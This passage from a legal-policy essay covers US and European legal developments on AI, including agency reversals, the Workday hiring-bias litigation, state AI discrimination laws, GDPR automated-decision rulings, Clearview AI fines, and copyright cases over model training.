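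Ferguson was chairman a year later, when the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to review its earlier orders. On December 22, 2025, the FTC set the Rytr order aside. Alston & Bird's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* reports that the FTC found that the original complaint had not met the requirements of the FTC Act and that the order placed too heavy a burden on AI innovation. The law firm Mintz (2026) adds that the FTC found hardly any evidence that the tool had injured consumers or was likely to. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025), two Republican commissioners made the decision while the other three seats on the commission were vacant.

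The FTC Act lets the agency reopen its own orders without a judge's approval when it thinks the public interest requires it. The FTC used this power to replace Rite Aid's 2010 security order with a much stricter one that bans facial recognition. Orders that a court has entered, such as Ring's, are harder to undo because a judge has to agree to the change. Rite Aid's newer order falls in between, because its deletion clause is in a commission order attached to the court's.

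The reasoning behind the reversal does not apply to every earlier order. Rytr's case depended on what customers might do with a general tool, and Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) predicts that the agency will want evidence of harm before it calls such a product unfair. The Rite Aid complaint, by contrast, described people whom staff had stopped and searched. Everalbum and OkCupid allegedly broke promises to their users, which the FTC can treat as deception without proving a separate injury.

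Lawyers responded to the reversal as they had to the orders. Within days or weeks, several firms, including Hogan Lovells, which had represented Everalbum, had told clients what it meant for their products. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* described it as the first FTC action to rely expressly on the administration's AI policy. So a published decision to drop a case also spreads, and companies can read it as permission. According to *FTC Oversight Hearing* (VanDruff and Cahill, 2026), Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that oversees the FTC, named reform of consent decrees as a priority in April 2026.

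Rytr can offer its review tool again because the FTC set aside its order. The FTC can alter or set aside any of its orders, so Everalbum could ask for the same, but that would not restore the models it deleted.

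## What happens when agencies withdraw their guidance

Agencies can drop guidance more easily than orders. The FTC had to formally reopen the Rytr case before it could drop the order, but the EEOC took its 2023 guidance on AI in hiring off its website on January 27, 2025, a week after Donald Trump returned to office. Other agencies made similar reversals over the next year. Together these reversals work as a natural experiment, because they should have ended claims that depended on an agency's support but not claims that rested on a statute.

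### What the government took back

The Supreme Court had weakened the agencies' influence before the change of president. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, a federal judge who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the responsible agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), and judges must now find a statute's "single, best meaning" for themselves. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), which the Court left in place, a judge may still give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to write binding rules, as it did for the EEOC under the age and disability laws, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

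In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it national policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" and directed agencies to give such cases low priority. A president can influence which cases agencies bring but can't amend Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, into which Congress wrote disparate impact in 1991. A rejected job applicant can therefore still sue for disparate impact, but can expect little help from the EEOC.

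The Justice Department's reversal had a larger legal effect. On December 10, 2025, it rescinded its disparate impact rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money. As Chang notes, it reasoned that Title VI itself bars only intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court had held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so only the government could enforce the rules, which were the only source of the duty to avoid disparate impact. Other departments have their own versions, but if a police force buys crime prediction software with a Justice Department grant, that department's Title VI rules no longer require it to avoid a discriminatory effect.

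In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including its two circulars on adverse action notices, though lenders must still send accurate notices. In November it proposed rewriting Regulation B to say that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate impact claims. That proposal matters more to borrowers than the circulars did, because a regulation has the force of law, the act does not mention disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the act covers it. After *Loper Bright*, a court could disagree with the bureau's new reading, but a borrower would have to win that argument before the court considered the facts.

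### Older applicants and the EEOC's reading

Workday cited *Loper Bright* to challenge the age claim in *Mobley*. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in a way that would deprive "any individual" of job opportunities. An applicant is an individual but not yet an employee, so each side can find support in the sentence. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, each with all its judges sitting, held that applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the act. In *Mobley*, Judge Rita Lin relied on *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2017), in which a trial judge in her district had held the opposite.

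In January 2026 Workday argued that *Rabin* had rested on *Chevron* deference to the EEOC and was no longer valid. It also pointed to failed attempts in Congress to add applicants to the act. On March 6, according to HR Dive, Judge Lin rejected both arguments. She held that *Rabin* had not depended on deference, and that the Supreme Court had already rejected arguments like the one about Congress. She also found the EEOC's longstanding view that the act covers applicants persuasive under *Skidmore*. The lawyer Heather Bussing thought the outcome unsurprising. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, she explained that *Loper Bright* frees judges from having to follow agencies' interpretations but still lets them consider those interpretations.

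Judge Lin's ruling is a weaker test of withdrawn guidance than it looks. She could still cite the EEOC's interpretation of the law on older applicants, which is separate from its AI guidance and much older. She did not have to decide how much weight to give a view the agency had abandoned. If the EEOC now reversed that interpretation, applicants would lose a supporting argument, but the new interpretation would also carry little weight because courts applying *Skidmore* defer more to agencies whose views have been consistent.

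Under Title VII, a worker needs a letter from the EEOC before suing an employer, and the statute gives the agency 180 days to deal with the complaint first. An EEOC regulation allowed it to send the letter sooner, but in 2025 Eric Komitee, a federal judge in New York, held that the agency had no power to do this. When the worker asked him to defer to the EEOC, he answered that this belonged in "a parallel universe in which Loper Bright had been decided the other way", as Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court Rules EEOC Early Right-to-Sue Regulation Is Incompatible* (2025) reports. *Loper Bright* may not fully explain the ruling, because the federal appeals court in Washington had struck down the same regulation decades earlier, while *Chevron* was still the law.

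Judge Lin refused Workday an early appeal on the age question because it would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation", according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). She had already provisionally certified the group, and both sides were well into gathering evidence. The Ninth Circuit could still side with the Seventh and Eleventh after a final judgment. Such a ruling would end the disparate impact claim for the more than 15,000 older applicants who have joined, but not the claims about race, sex and disability.

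### Testing Chang's argument

Chang concludes from these events that a legal theory survives the loss of agency support if it rests on a statute and the common law, but not if it rests on guidance. Chang's example is the agent theory, which rests on the word "agent" in Title VII, not on deference to the EEOC. Chang thinks *Loper Bright* even helps applicants, because a judge looking for the best meaning of an old legal term will turn to the common law. The Supreme Court did so in two 1998 harassment cases, *Ellerth* and *Faragher*, when it used an earlier edition of the *Restatement* to decide when an employer is liable for its supervisors' conduct.

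So far the case has gone as Chang's argument predicts. Judge Lin certified the nationwide group less than four months after the EEOC deleted its guidance, and she has since let the main claims proceed. The agency's support had also had little effect earlier, because in 2024 she rejected the theory that the EEOC had argued at greatest length.

Chang argues less convincingly that the EEOC's 2024 brief for Mobley still carries weight under *Skidmore*. The brief cited guidance that the agency later deleted, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. Under *Skidmore*, courts consider whether an agency's view is consistent with its earlier and later statements, so Workday could point to the deletion.

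A statutory basis protects a legal theory from a change of president, but appeals courts can still disagree about what the statute means. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits relied on a statute's text when they ruled against older applicants. *Chevron* was still in force, but the judges thought the text was clear enough that the EEOC's view did not matter. An appeals court could likewise read "agent" narrowly, as the Ninth Circuit did for individual supervisors in *Miller*.

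Private lawyers now have to prove the case without the EEOC, and the argument has moved to the evidence. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age group and to refuse wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and said there was no evidence that its AI had scored the people who joined. It also argued that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. None of these arguments depends on the EEOC's views. If the applicants lose here, it will probably be because they could not show that the software treated them all similarly.

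### What the states had already adopted

In the 2023 guidance, the EEOC had told employers that Title VII's disparate impact test applies to software that selects people, and that they could be responsible for a tool even if a vendor had built it. It also explained a rule of thumb from 1978 that a group's selection rate calls for a closer look if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a program passes 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the lower rate is half the higher one, so it falls below that threshold.

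Several states now have rules on the same subject.

| State | Timing | What the rules do | Closest federal idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, first act | Passed May 2024; repealed before it started | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Disparate impact |
| Illinois | Passed August 2024; in effect from January 2026 | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and must tell workers when they use AI | Disparate impact applied to hiring software |
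| California | Proposed 2024; in effect from October 2025 | Employers answer for discrimination by automated systems, an "agent" can include a vendor, and bias testing counts as evidence | Disparate impact; responsibility for vendors' tools |
| New Jersey | Proposed 2024; adopted December 2025 | Confirms that state civil rights law covers disparate impact, including from automated tools | Disparate impact |
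| Colorado, second act | Passed May 2026; starts January 2027 | People get notice of automated decisions and reasons for bad outcomes | The adverse action notice in credit |

Most of these states began their work before the federal government withdrew its guidance, so the withdrawal was not what prompted them. Colorado and Illinois legislated while the EEOC's guidance was still in place, and California and New Jersey had already published their proposals when it was withdrawn. The withdrawal probably gave the states another reason to finish. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that New York and New Jersey completed new disparate impact protections after Executive Order 14281.

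There is also little sign that the states copied the guidance. The main idea they share with it, disparate impact, dates to *Griggs* in 1971 and was available to any state legislator. California's definition of an agent resembles those in court rulings. The states and the EEOC most likely drew on the same older law, which would also explain why the state rules did not depend on the guidance.

States can also enforce laws after federal agencies withdraw their guidance on them. Massachusetts announced its settlement with the student lender Earnest two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars. The state alleged, among other things, that Earnest had given rejected applicants inaccurate reasons for the denial.

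### Colorado's law, halted and replaced

Colorado's first act was the broadest of these laws because it covered important decisions in many sectors, including jobs, housing, lending and insurance. Legislators had postponed its start to June 30, 2026. On April 9, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. The company argued, among other constitutional objections, that the act would violate the First Amendment's protection of speech by forcing developers to rework their models' outputs to suit the state's views, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. This was the federal government's first action against a state AI law under an executive order that Trump had signed the previous December.

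The department relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes its objections that the act compelled developers to discriminate by race or sex and that it permitted discrimination meant to promote diversity. If a court accepted the first objection, the effect could reach well beyond Colorado, because any disparate impact law gives companies a reason to watch their results by race. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that disparate impact and equal protection would eventually conflict, and the Supreme Court has not settled the matter.

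The Colorado case did not settle the question either. On April 27 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung ordered that the state could not enforce the act until the court had ruled on an injunction request that xAI had not yet filed. He also protected companies from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after that ruling. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order followed a joint motion by xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's own attorney general, Phil Weiser. Because both sides agreed to the pause, it gives other courts no reason to think that such laws are unconstitutional.

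Seventeen days later, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. The lawsuit probably hurried the change, though legislators had doubts before it was filed. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the 2024 act and its replacement. The new law covers automated technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes its focus as transparency and consumer rights. Vendors must document their systems for the deployers who use them. Deployers must tell people about the technology and explain bad outcomes to them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the state had removed many of the testing and safety requirements.

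The duty to explain is the part of Colorado's draft rules most likely to have been borrowed from federal law. Deployers must give the principal reasons for a bad outcome, and a vague reference to "internal policies" is not enough, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. Under Regulation B, the same explanation from lenders has long been insufficient. Colorado's legislators certainly had credit law in mind, since the act contains special provisions for creditors (Holland & Knight, 2026). This makes it likely, though not certain, that the rules' drafters copied Regulation B. If the rules take effect in this form, people in Colorado will have a right to reasons for bad outcomes in employment, housing and health care, a right that the Eightfold lawsuit cannot win for job seekers.

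Critics of the agent theory say it would cripple software companies. Chang answers that vendors and employers can divide the risk by contract. Colorado's new act limits this option by voiding any clause that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of the technology, so a vendor there could not pass that cost on to its customers.

The rules and the act are due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Colorado's Department of Law has promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants that promise in the rules themselves because a policy statement does not bind future enforcement, as Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Businesses in Colorado therefore have the same complaint that job applicants could make about the EEOC, which is that an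 agency can change its policy.

California has separate rules on automated decisions under its privacy law, and they take effect the same day. Many systems may fall outside these rules because the privacy law covers only certain businesses, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

### Preemption without a statute

Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, told the attorney general to create a Justice Department team solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also makes states whose AI laws count as "onerous" ineligible for some federal broadband money. Political scientists would call this funding condition coercion, and it may influence what states pass, but neither measure displaces a state law. That requires a valid federal law, normally a statute or a regulation that Congress has authorised, and a state law that conflicts with it or enters a field that Congress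 has reserved. Congress has passed no such statute on AI.

The FTC has tried to find a basis for overriding state AI laws in existing federal law. On July 1, 2026, its commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement about preemption. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a law like Colorado's first AI act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The president's order had asked the FTC to explain how its ban on deception overrides state laws that make developers alter truthful outputs. The argument is that a company deceives its customers if it changes accurate results to satisfy a state.

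This doesn't fit Colorado's second act well, because telling people why they lost an apartment doesn't change any output. A policy statement is also only guidance. EPIC told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law, and *Loper Bright* strengthens that objection, because a judge would owe the FTC's reading of its own statute no more deference than Judge Lin owed the EEOC's. Courts were sceptical of such statements even under *Chevron*. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's published view that its approval of drug labels preempted state lawsuits.

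The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not preempt laws that apply to everyone or rules for deployers.

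Most of the discrimination laws in the table would therefore survive, because they mainly govern how employers and other deployers use AI. Colorado's requirement that vendors document their systems is more at risk, since a court might treat it as an obligation about risk transparency.

By the end of November 2026, no court had ruled on the theories of the Justice Department or the FTC, and Congress had passed no legislation on the issue. Democrats take control of the House in January. On November 19, Trahan proposed a federal floor instead, which would leave stricter state laws in place and override weaker ones. That would require deciding which laws are stricter. Colorado's first act required more care from companies, and its second gives people more explanation, so it isn't obvious which protects people more.

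## How rulings and penalties cross national borders

Congress could end the dispute over state AI laws by passing a statute, because federal and state governments are bound by the same constitution. Separate countries usually have no such common authority. The main exception is the European Union, whose members share a court that makes the final decision on EU law. Elsewhere, a decision can spread when regulators in several countries pursue the same company, or when judges and legislators adopt a foreign idea they find persuasive.

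### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

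The word "solely" leaves an obvious way to avoid the rule when two companies are involved. The company that calculates a score can say its customer made the decision, as CoreLogic and Workday did, and the customer can say a member of staff approved the result.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its customers made the decisions. The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse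 a loan when the score is too low.

The European judges were mainly worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, the agency would owe the borrower no explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because it doesn't know how the agency works out the score. The judges asked how heavily the lender relied on the score, whereas the Second Circuit, in the CoreLogic case, counted the steps between the vendor's product and the refusal.

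*SCHUFA* left open what a credit agency had to tell people. The question came up when an Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also showed her a very good score, which did not explain the refusal. A court-appointed expert thought she should get the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

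The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gave rejected applicants a right to an explanation that differs from an American adverse action notice. The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms the applicant can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets that standard. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. The rejected car-loan applicant described earlier might learn how much less of her card limits she would have had to use to get the loan. An American notice doesn't have to tell her that, though lenders must send it without being asked.

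The agency can't refuse outright by claiming a trade secret. It has to show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Austria had a law that generally excluded access when a trade secret was at stake, and the CJEU ruled that courts can't apply it in these cases.

### From credit to job seekers, drivers and social media

The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves the national court to decide the dispute. As PayTechLaw's *ECJ on data processing practices of credit agencies* explains, national courts must follow that interpretation in later cases. They still have to determine whether a particular score was decisive, which has limited the reach of *SCHUFA*.

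Austria's public employment service built a program, AMAS, that estimated each job seeker's chance of finding work and sorted people into high, medium and low groups. People in the low group could still use 90 to 95% of the support on offer but not expensive specialist training. Austria's data protection authority banned the program in 2020, and a lower court lifted the ban. On appeal, the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), waited for the CJEU to decide *SCHUFA* and ruled two weeks later.

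The Austrian judges reproduced 34 paragraphs of *SCHUFA* and applied them to the employment service. They held that AMAS's estimate could be an automated decision even though an adviser made the final choice of group. Advisers had been trained and instructed not to accept the result unquestioningly. The judges thought this might show that the program wasn't the only influence, but it could still be the decisive one. They sent the case back because nobody had established how advisers used the estimates, and the employment service then won on the facts. The case is the clearest proven link between credit scoring and another sector.

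In September 2025 the lower court found that the advisers, not the program, made the decisions. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that advisers interviewed each person first, could correct the program's value, and knew it would not overwrite their correction. Managers could also check whether an adviser was routinely accepting the results. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to go along with an algorithm's recommendation, but the court saw no sign that these advisers would. As PPC Land reports it, the court relied on safeguards and instructions, with no figures on how often advisers overruled the program. Those figures would have been better evidence, as they would be for Workday. The ruling came too late to help the employment service, which had already deleted the data and abandoned the project,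 according to VOL.AT.

In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) cited the job-seeker ruling in a dispute over a credit agency's score that a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court had thought it enough that the company could have relied on the score. The higher court disagreed, holding that the right to an explanation depends on a concrete decision that affected the person. This requirement is an obstacle because people may know that a company checked their score without knowing what it did next.

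A German regional court has made a related point easier for claimants to prove. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), LG Bayreuth held that a score is presumed decisive if the other business paid for it, unless that business or the agency shows otherwise. Under that presumption, the Austrian claimant would still have had to show that there was a decision, but not that the score was decisive. The German and Austrian courts were applying the same binding judgment. The CJEU may narrow their differences in a new Austrian case about online retailers' own risk scoring, which it received in November 2025, according to Westphal's *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring* (2025).

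Regulators have applied *SCHUFA* more quickly than courts. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that the same logic covers AI systems that prepare decisions for people to make, according to DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI*. In 2025, Austria's data protection authority prohibited the agency KSV1870 from scoring a consumer for automated decisions without consent. Datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the complaint, brought by the privacy group noyb, arose from an online application to an electricity supplier. The Austrian case extends *SCHUFA* beyond banks, but it still concerns a credit score.

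Some Article 22 cases about work do not depend on *SCHUFA*. Amsterdam judges applied the article to the ride-hailing companies Ola and Uber in March 2021, more than two years before that ruling. In the Ola case they ordered the company to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, which van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe as a first for a Dutch court. In 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million for using software to deactivate drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that no human reviewed the software's decisions. The conduct therefore fell within the plain words of Article 22, and the regulator did not need the CJEU's wider reading.

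A Dutch court has also applied Article 22 to a social media company. In October 2023, after the Dutch doctoral student Danny Mekić criticised the European Commission, X hid his account from search suggestions without telling him, a practice known as shadowbanning. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ordered X to explain the automated decision, including its "reputation scores" for users, or pay €4,000 a day, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. X claimed trade secrecy on appeal, but in April 2026 the appeals court ordered it to give Mekić extensive access to his data. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) stresses that trade secrets gave X no general right to refuse. *Dun & Bradstreet* had already established that rule across the EU.

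Fraud scores are a weaker example. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that flagged people as likely benefit cheats, but the court relied on the European Convention on Human Rights and ruled three years before *SCHUFA*.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's text after leaving the EU, but its courts no longer have to follow new CJEU rulings. In 2025 Parliament replaced Article 22 with looser rules allowing most automated decisions that don't involve sensitive data, as long as people can challenge them.

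### Clearview AI, one database and many regulators

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photos from websites and social media to build a search engine for faces, which it sells mainly to police. After the New York Times described the business in January 2020, regulators on three continents investigated the same conduct.

| Regulator and date | Legal ground | Penalty | What happened next |
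|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, November 2021 | Collecting sensitive data without consent | Order to stop and delete | A tribunal largely agreed in 2023; the regulator gave up further enforcement in 2024 |
| Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, December 2021 | Collecting biometric data without consent, for an improper purpose | Orders to stop and delete | Clearview lost a court challenge in British Columbia and most of one in Alberta |
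| Italy, early 2022 | GDPR: no lawful basis, misuse of biometric data, lack of transparency | €20 million | No known payment |
| United Kingdom, May 2022 | Similar GDPR breaches | £7.55 million | Still in dispute when the Upper Tribunal ruled in 2025 |
| Greece, July 2022 | Similar GDPR breaches | €20 million | No known payment |
| France, October 2022 | GDPR: no lawful basis, ignoring people's rights, failure to cooperate | €20 million | A further €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying; no known payment |
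| Netherlands, September 2024 | Similar GDPR breaches | €30.5 million | No known payment |

Some of these cases are directly linked. The British and Australian regulators investigated Clearview together, as did Canada's federal and provincial commissioners. In May 2021 Privacy International, noyb and two other campaign groups filed coordinated complaints in Britain, France, Italy, Greece and Austria. Austria's authority also ruled against Clearview, in 2023, but did not fine it.

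The three authorities that each fined Clearview €20 million may simply have chosen the maximum, which is a simpler explanation than copying. The GDPR caps the most serious fines at €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and 4% of Clearview's turnover was far below €20 million. The authorities acted separately because the GDPR's system of a single lead regulator applies only to companies with a base in the EU, and Clearview has none.

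Clearview's European fines outside Britain come to more than €95 million, including the French supplement, and the company has given no public sign of paying any of them. It says it has no offices or customers in the EU and isn't subject to the GDPR. A European regulator can't easily collect in the United States, because American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties, and the model state law on foreign money judgments excludes fines.

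The British case was about whether the law applied to Clearview at all. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals from the data regulator, overturned the fine. It accepted that Clearview's service involved monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, which can bring a foreign company under the GDPR. But by then Clearview's customers were all foreign police and security bodies, and the tribunal thought the law did not cover the activities of foreign governments.

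The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. It held that the exclusion protects areas such as national security that EU countries had kept for themselves, and that a private company can't claim it by selling to foreign governments. It also held that Clearview did its own monitoring by collecting and indexing the photos, whether or not anybody was watching a particular person. The ruling settled that British law applied, but it sent the case back to the lower tribunal and did not require Clearview to pay. The same reasoning could also apply to other foreign AI companies that collect data on British residents and sell only elsewhere.

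Regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers. Sweden fined its own police in 2021 for using the service, and the police had little choice but to accept the fine. Clearview also left the Canadian market in 2020 during the commissioners' investigation. Regulators have therefore probably done more to keep the product out of their countries than to remove their residents' faces from its database. In Illinois, where state law lets individuals sue over misuse of their biometric data, Clearview agreed in 2022 to stop selling database access to most private businesses across the United States. A separate class action gave people in the database a 23% stake in the company, which had too little cash for an ordinary settlement.

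Courts are careful about how far their orders extend, even when they can enforce them against the company. In March 2026 an Amsterdam judge granted an interim ban against Elon Musk's xAI and X over sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot. The order in Rechtbank Amsterdam (2026) covers images of people who live in the Netherlands, and the making and spreading of images there. One defendant was an Irish company, against which a Dutch order is much easier to enforce than against Clearview.

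### The Air Canada chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is probably the best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, which another page of the airline's website contradicted. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

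Lawyers around the world have written about Moffatt v. Air Canada, but no well-known judgment from outside Canada relies on it, though a small claims ruling that mentions it could easily have gone unnoticed. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, even in British Columbia. Foreign courts would also find little to borrow from this one, because the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and applied the ordinary rule that a business must take care over what it tells customers.

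Similar rulings in different countries can easily be mistaken for evidence that one influenced the other. Two weeks after *Moffatt*, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business information service responsible for its software's false report that a company was being struck off for lack of assets. The service couldn't blame the automation it had chosen to use. The two decisions look alike, but the Kiel court didn't need a Canadian small claims ruling to reach its decision, because it was applying German law on damage to a business's reputation.

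*Moffatt* was also a domestic dispute. In a harder case, ChatGPT wrongly linked an Australian mayor to a foreign bribery scandal, and he considered suing OpenAI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) uses the case to show how even a simple injury raises questions about which country's courts should hear a claim and which country's law should apply. The mayor didn't pursue the claim, so it produced no precedent.

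### Copyright, where courts reached different answers

Rights holders have sued developers in several countries for training generative models on enormous numbers of books, images and songs. Assunção noted in 2025 that Getty Images was suing the image-generator company Stability AI in more than one country at once. Because the courts were looking at similar technology, these cases are a useful test of whether judges reach similar legal conclusions from similar facts.

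| Case | What the court considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Delaware, February 2025 | Using legal summaries to train a competing legal search tool | Not fair use |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, California, June 2025 | Training a language model on books, and keeping a library of pirated ones | Training was fair use; the pirated library was not |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, California, June 2025 | Training a language model on books | Fair use, because the authors had not proved harm to their market |
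| *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, London, November 2025 | Bringing a model trained abroad into the UK | The model was not an infringing copy |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Munich, November 2025 | Song lyrics that a model had memorised | Infringement, both in the model and in its answers |

The American cases depended on fair use, a flexible defence that rests partly on how far the new use transforms the original and whether it harms the original's market. Two judges in the same San Francisco court disagreed within two days. William Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, which the law doesn't treat as unfair competition. Vince Chhabria replied in *Kadrey* that no schoolchild can produce an endless stream of competing books, and thought that training without permission would often be unlawful if authors brought proper evidence of harm. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5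 billion over its library of pirated books.

Britain has no general fair use defence, so Getty might have had a stronger case there. But it dropped its claim about training during the trial because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. It was left arguing that Stability's finished model was an illegal copy imported into the country. The judge accepted that a copy could be intangible, but held that the model did not store the pictures it was trained on.

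A week later the Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain the lyrics of nine German songs. It reasoned that ChatGPT could reproduce them almost word for word in response to simple prompts, so they must be fixed somewhere in the model's numerical values. An EU copyright exception allows companies to copy works to analyse them, unless the owner objects, but the court held that it doesn't cover works that remain in the finished model.

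The London and Munich rulings contradict each other less than their results suggest. Getty's case in London did not depend on the model reproducing its photos from memory, whereas the German case centred on memorised lyrics. The Munich court had also held its hearing before the London judgment appeared. The courts still disagree in principle about what counts as a copy. The London court requires the model to store the work, while the Munich court requires only that the work can be extracted from it. Another court could follow either ruling, though trial rulings like these are open to appeal.

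If liability depends on where the training happened, a developer can train in a lenient country and sell in a strict one. Under the Munich court's reasoning that would not help, because the model itself contains the copy. The EU's Court of Justice can eventually settle such disagreements within the EU, and in 2025 a Hungarian court sent it questions about Google's chatbot and a news publisher's articles. No court can settle disagreements between British, German and American courts.

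### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules for the rest of the world without anyone's agreement. It can work through companies, which find the EU market too big to leave and will apply the strictest rules everywhere if that costs less than running two versions of a product. It can also work through governments that copy EU law, often after their own exporters have had to comply with it.

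Data protection rules have crossed borders through both company policy and legislation. Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide in 2018. Brazil's data protection law, passed that year, lets people ask for a review of decisions made solely by automated processing, and China's 2021 law lets them refuse such decisions when the effects are serious. Both provisions closely resemble Article 22 of the GDPR, and Brazil's drafters certainly knew the European text. But the EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling does not bind courts in Brazil or China. Judges there may read "solely" as narrowly as they like, much as Italian and Dutch judges interpreted their versions of the French civil code in their own way.

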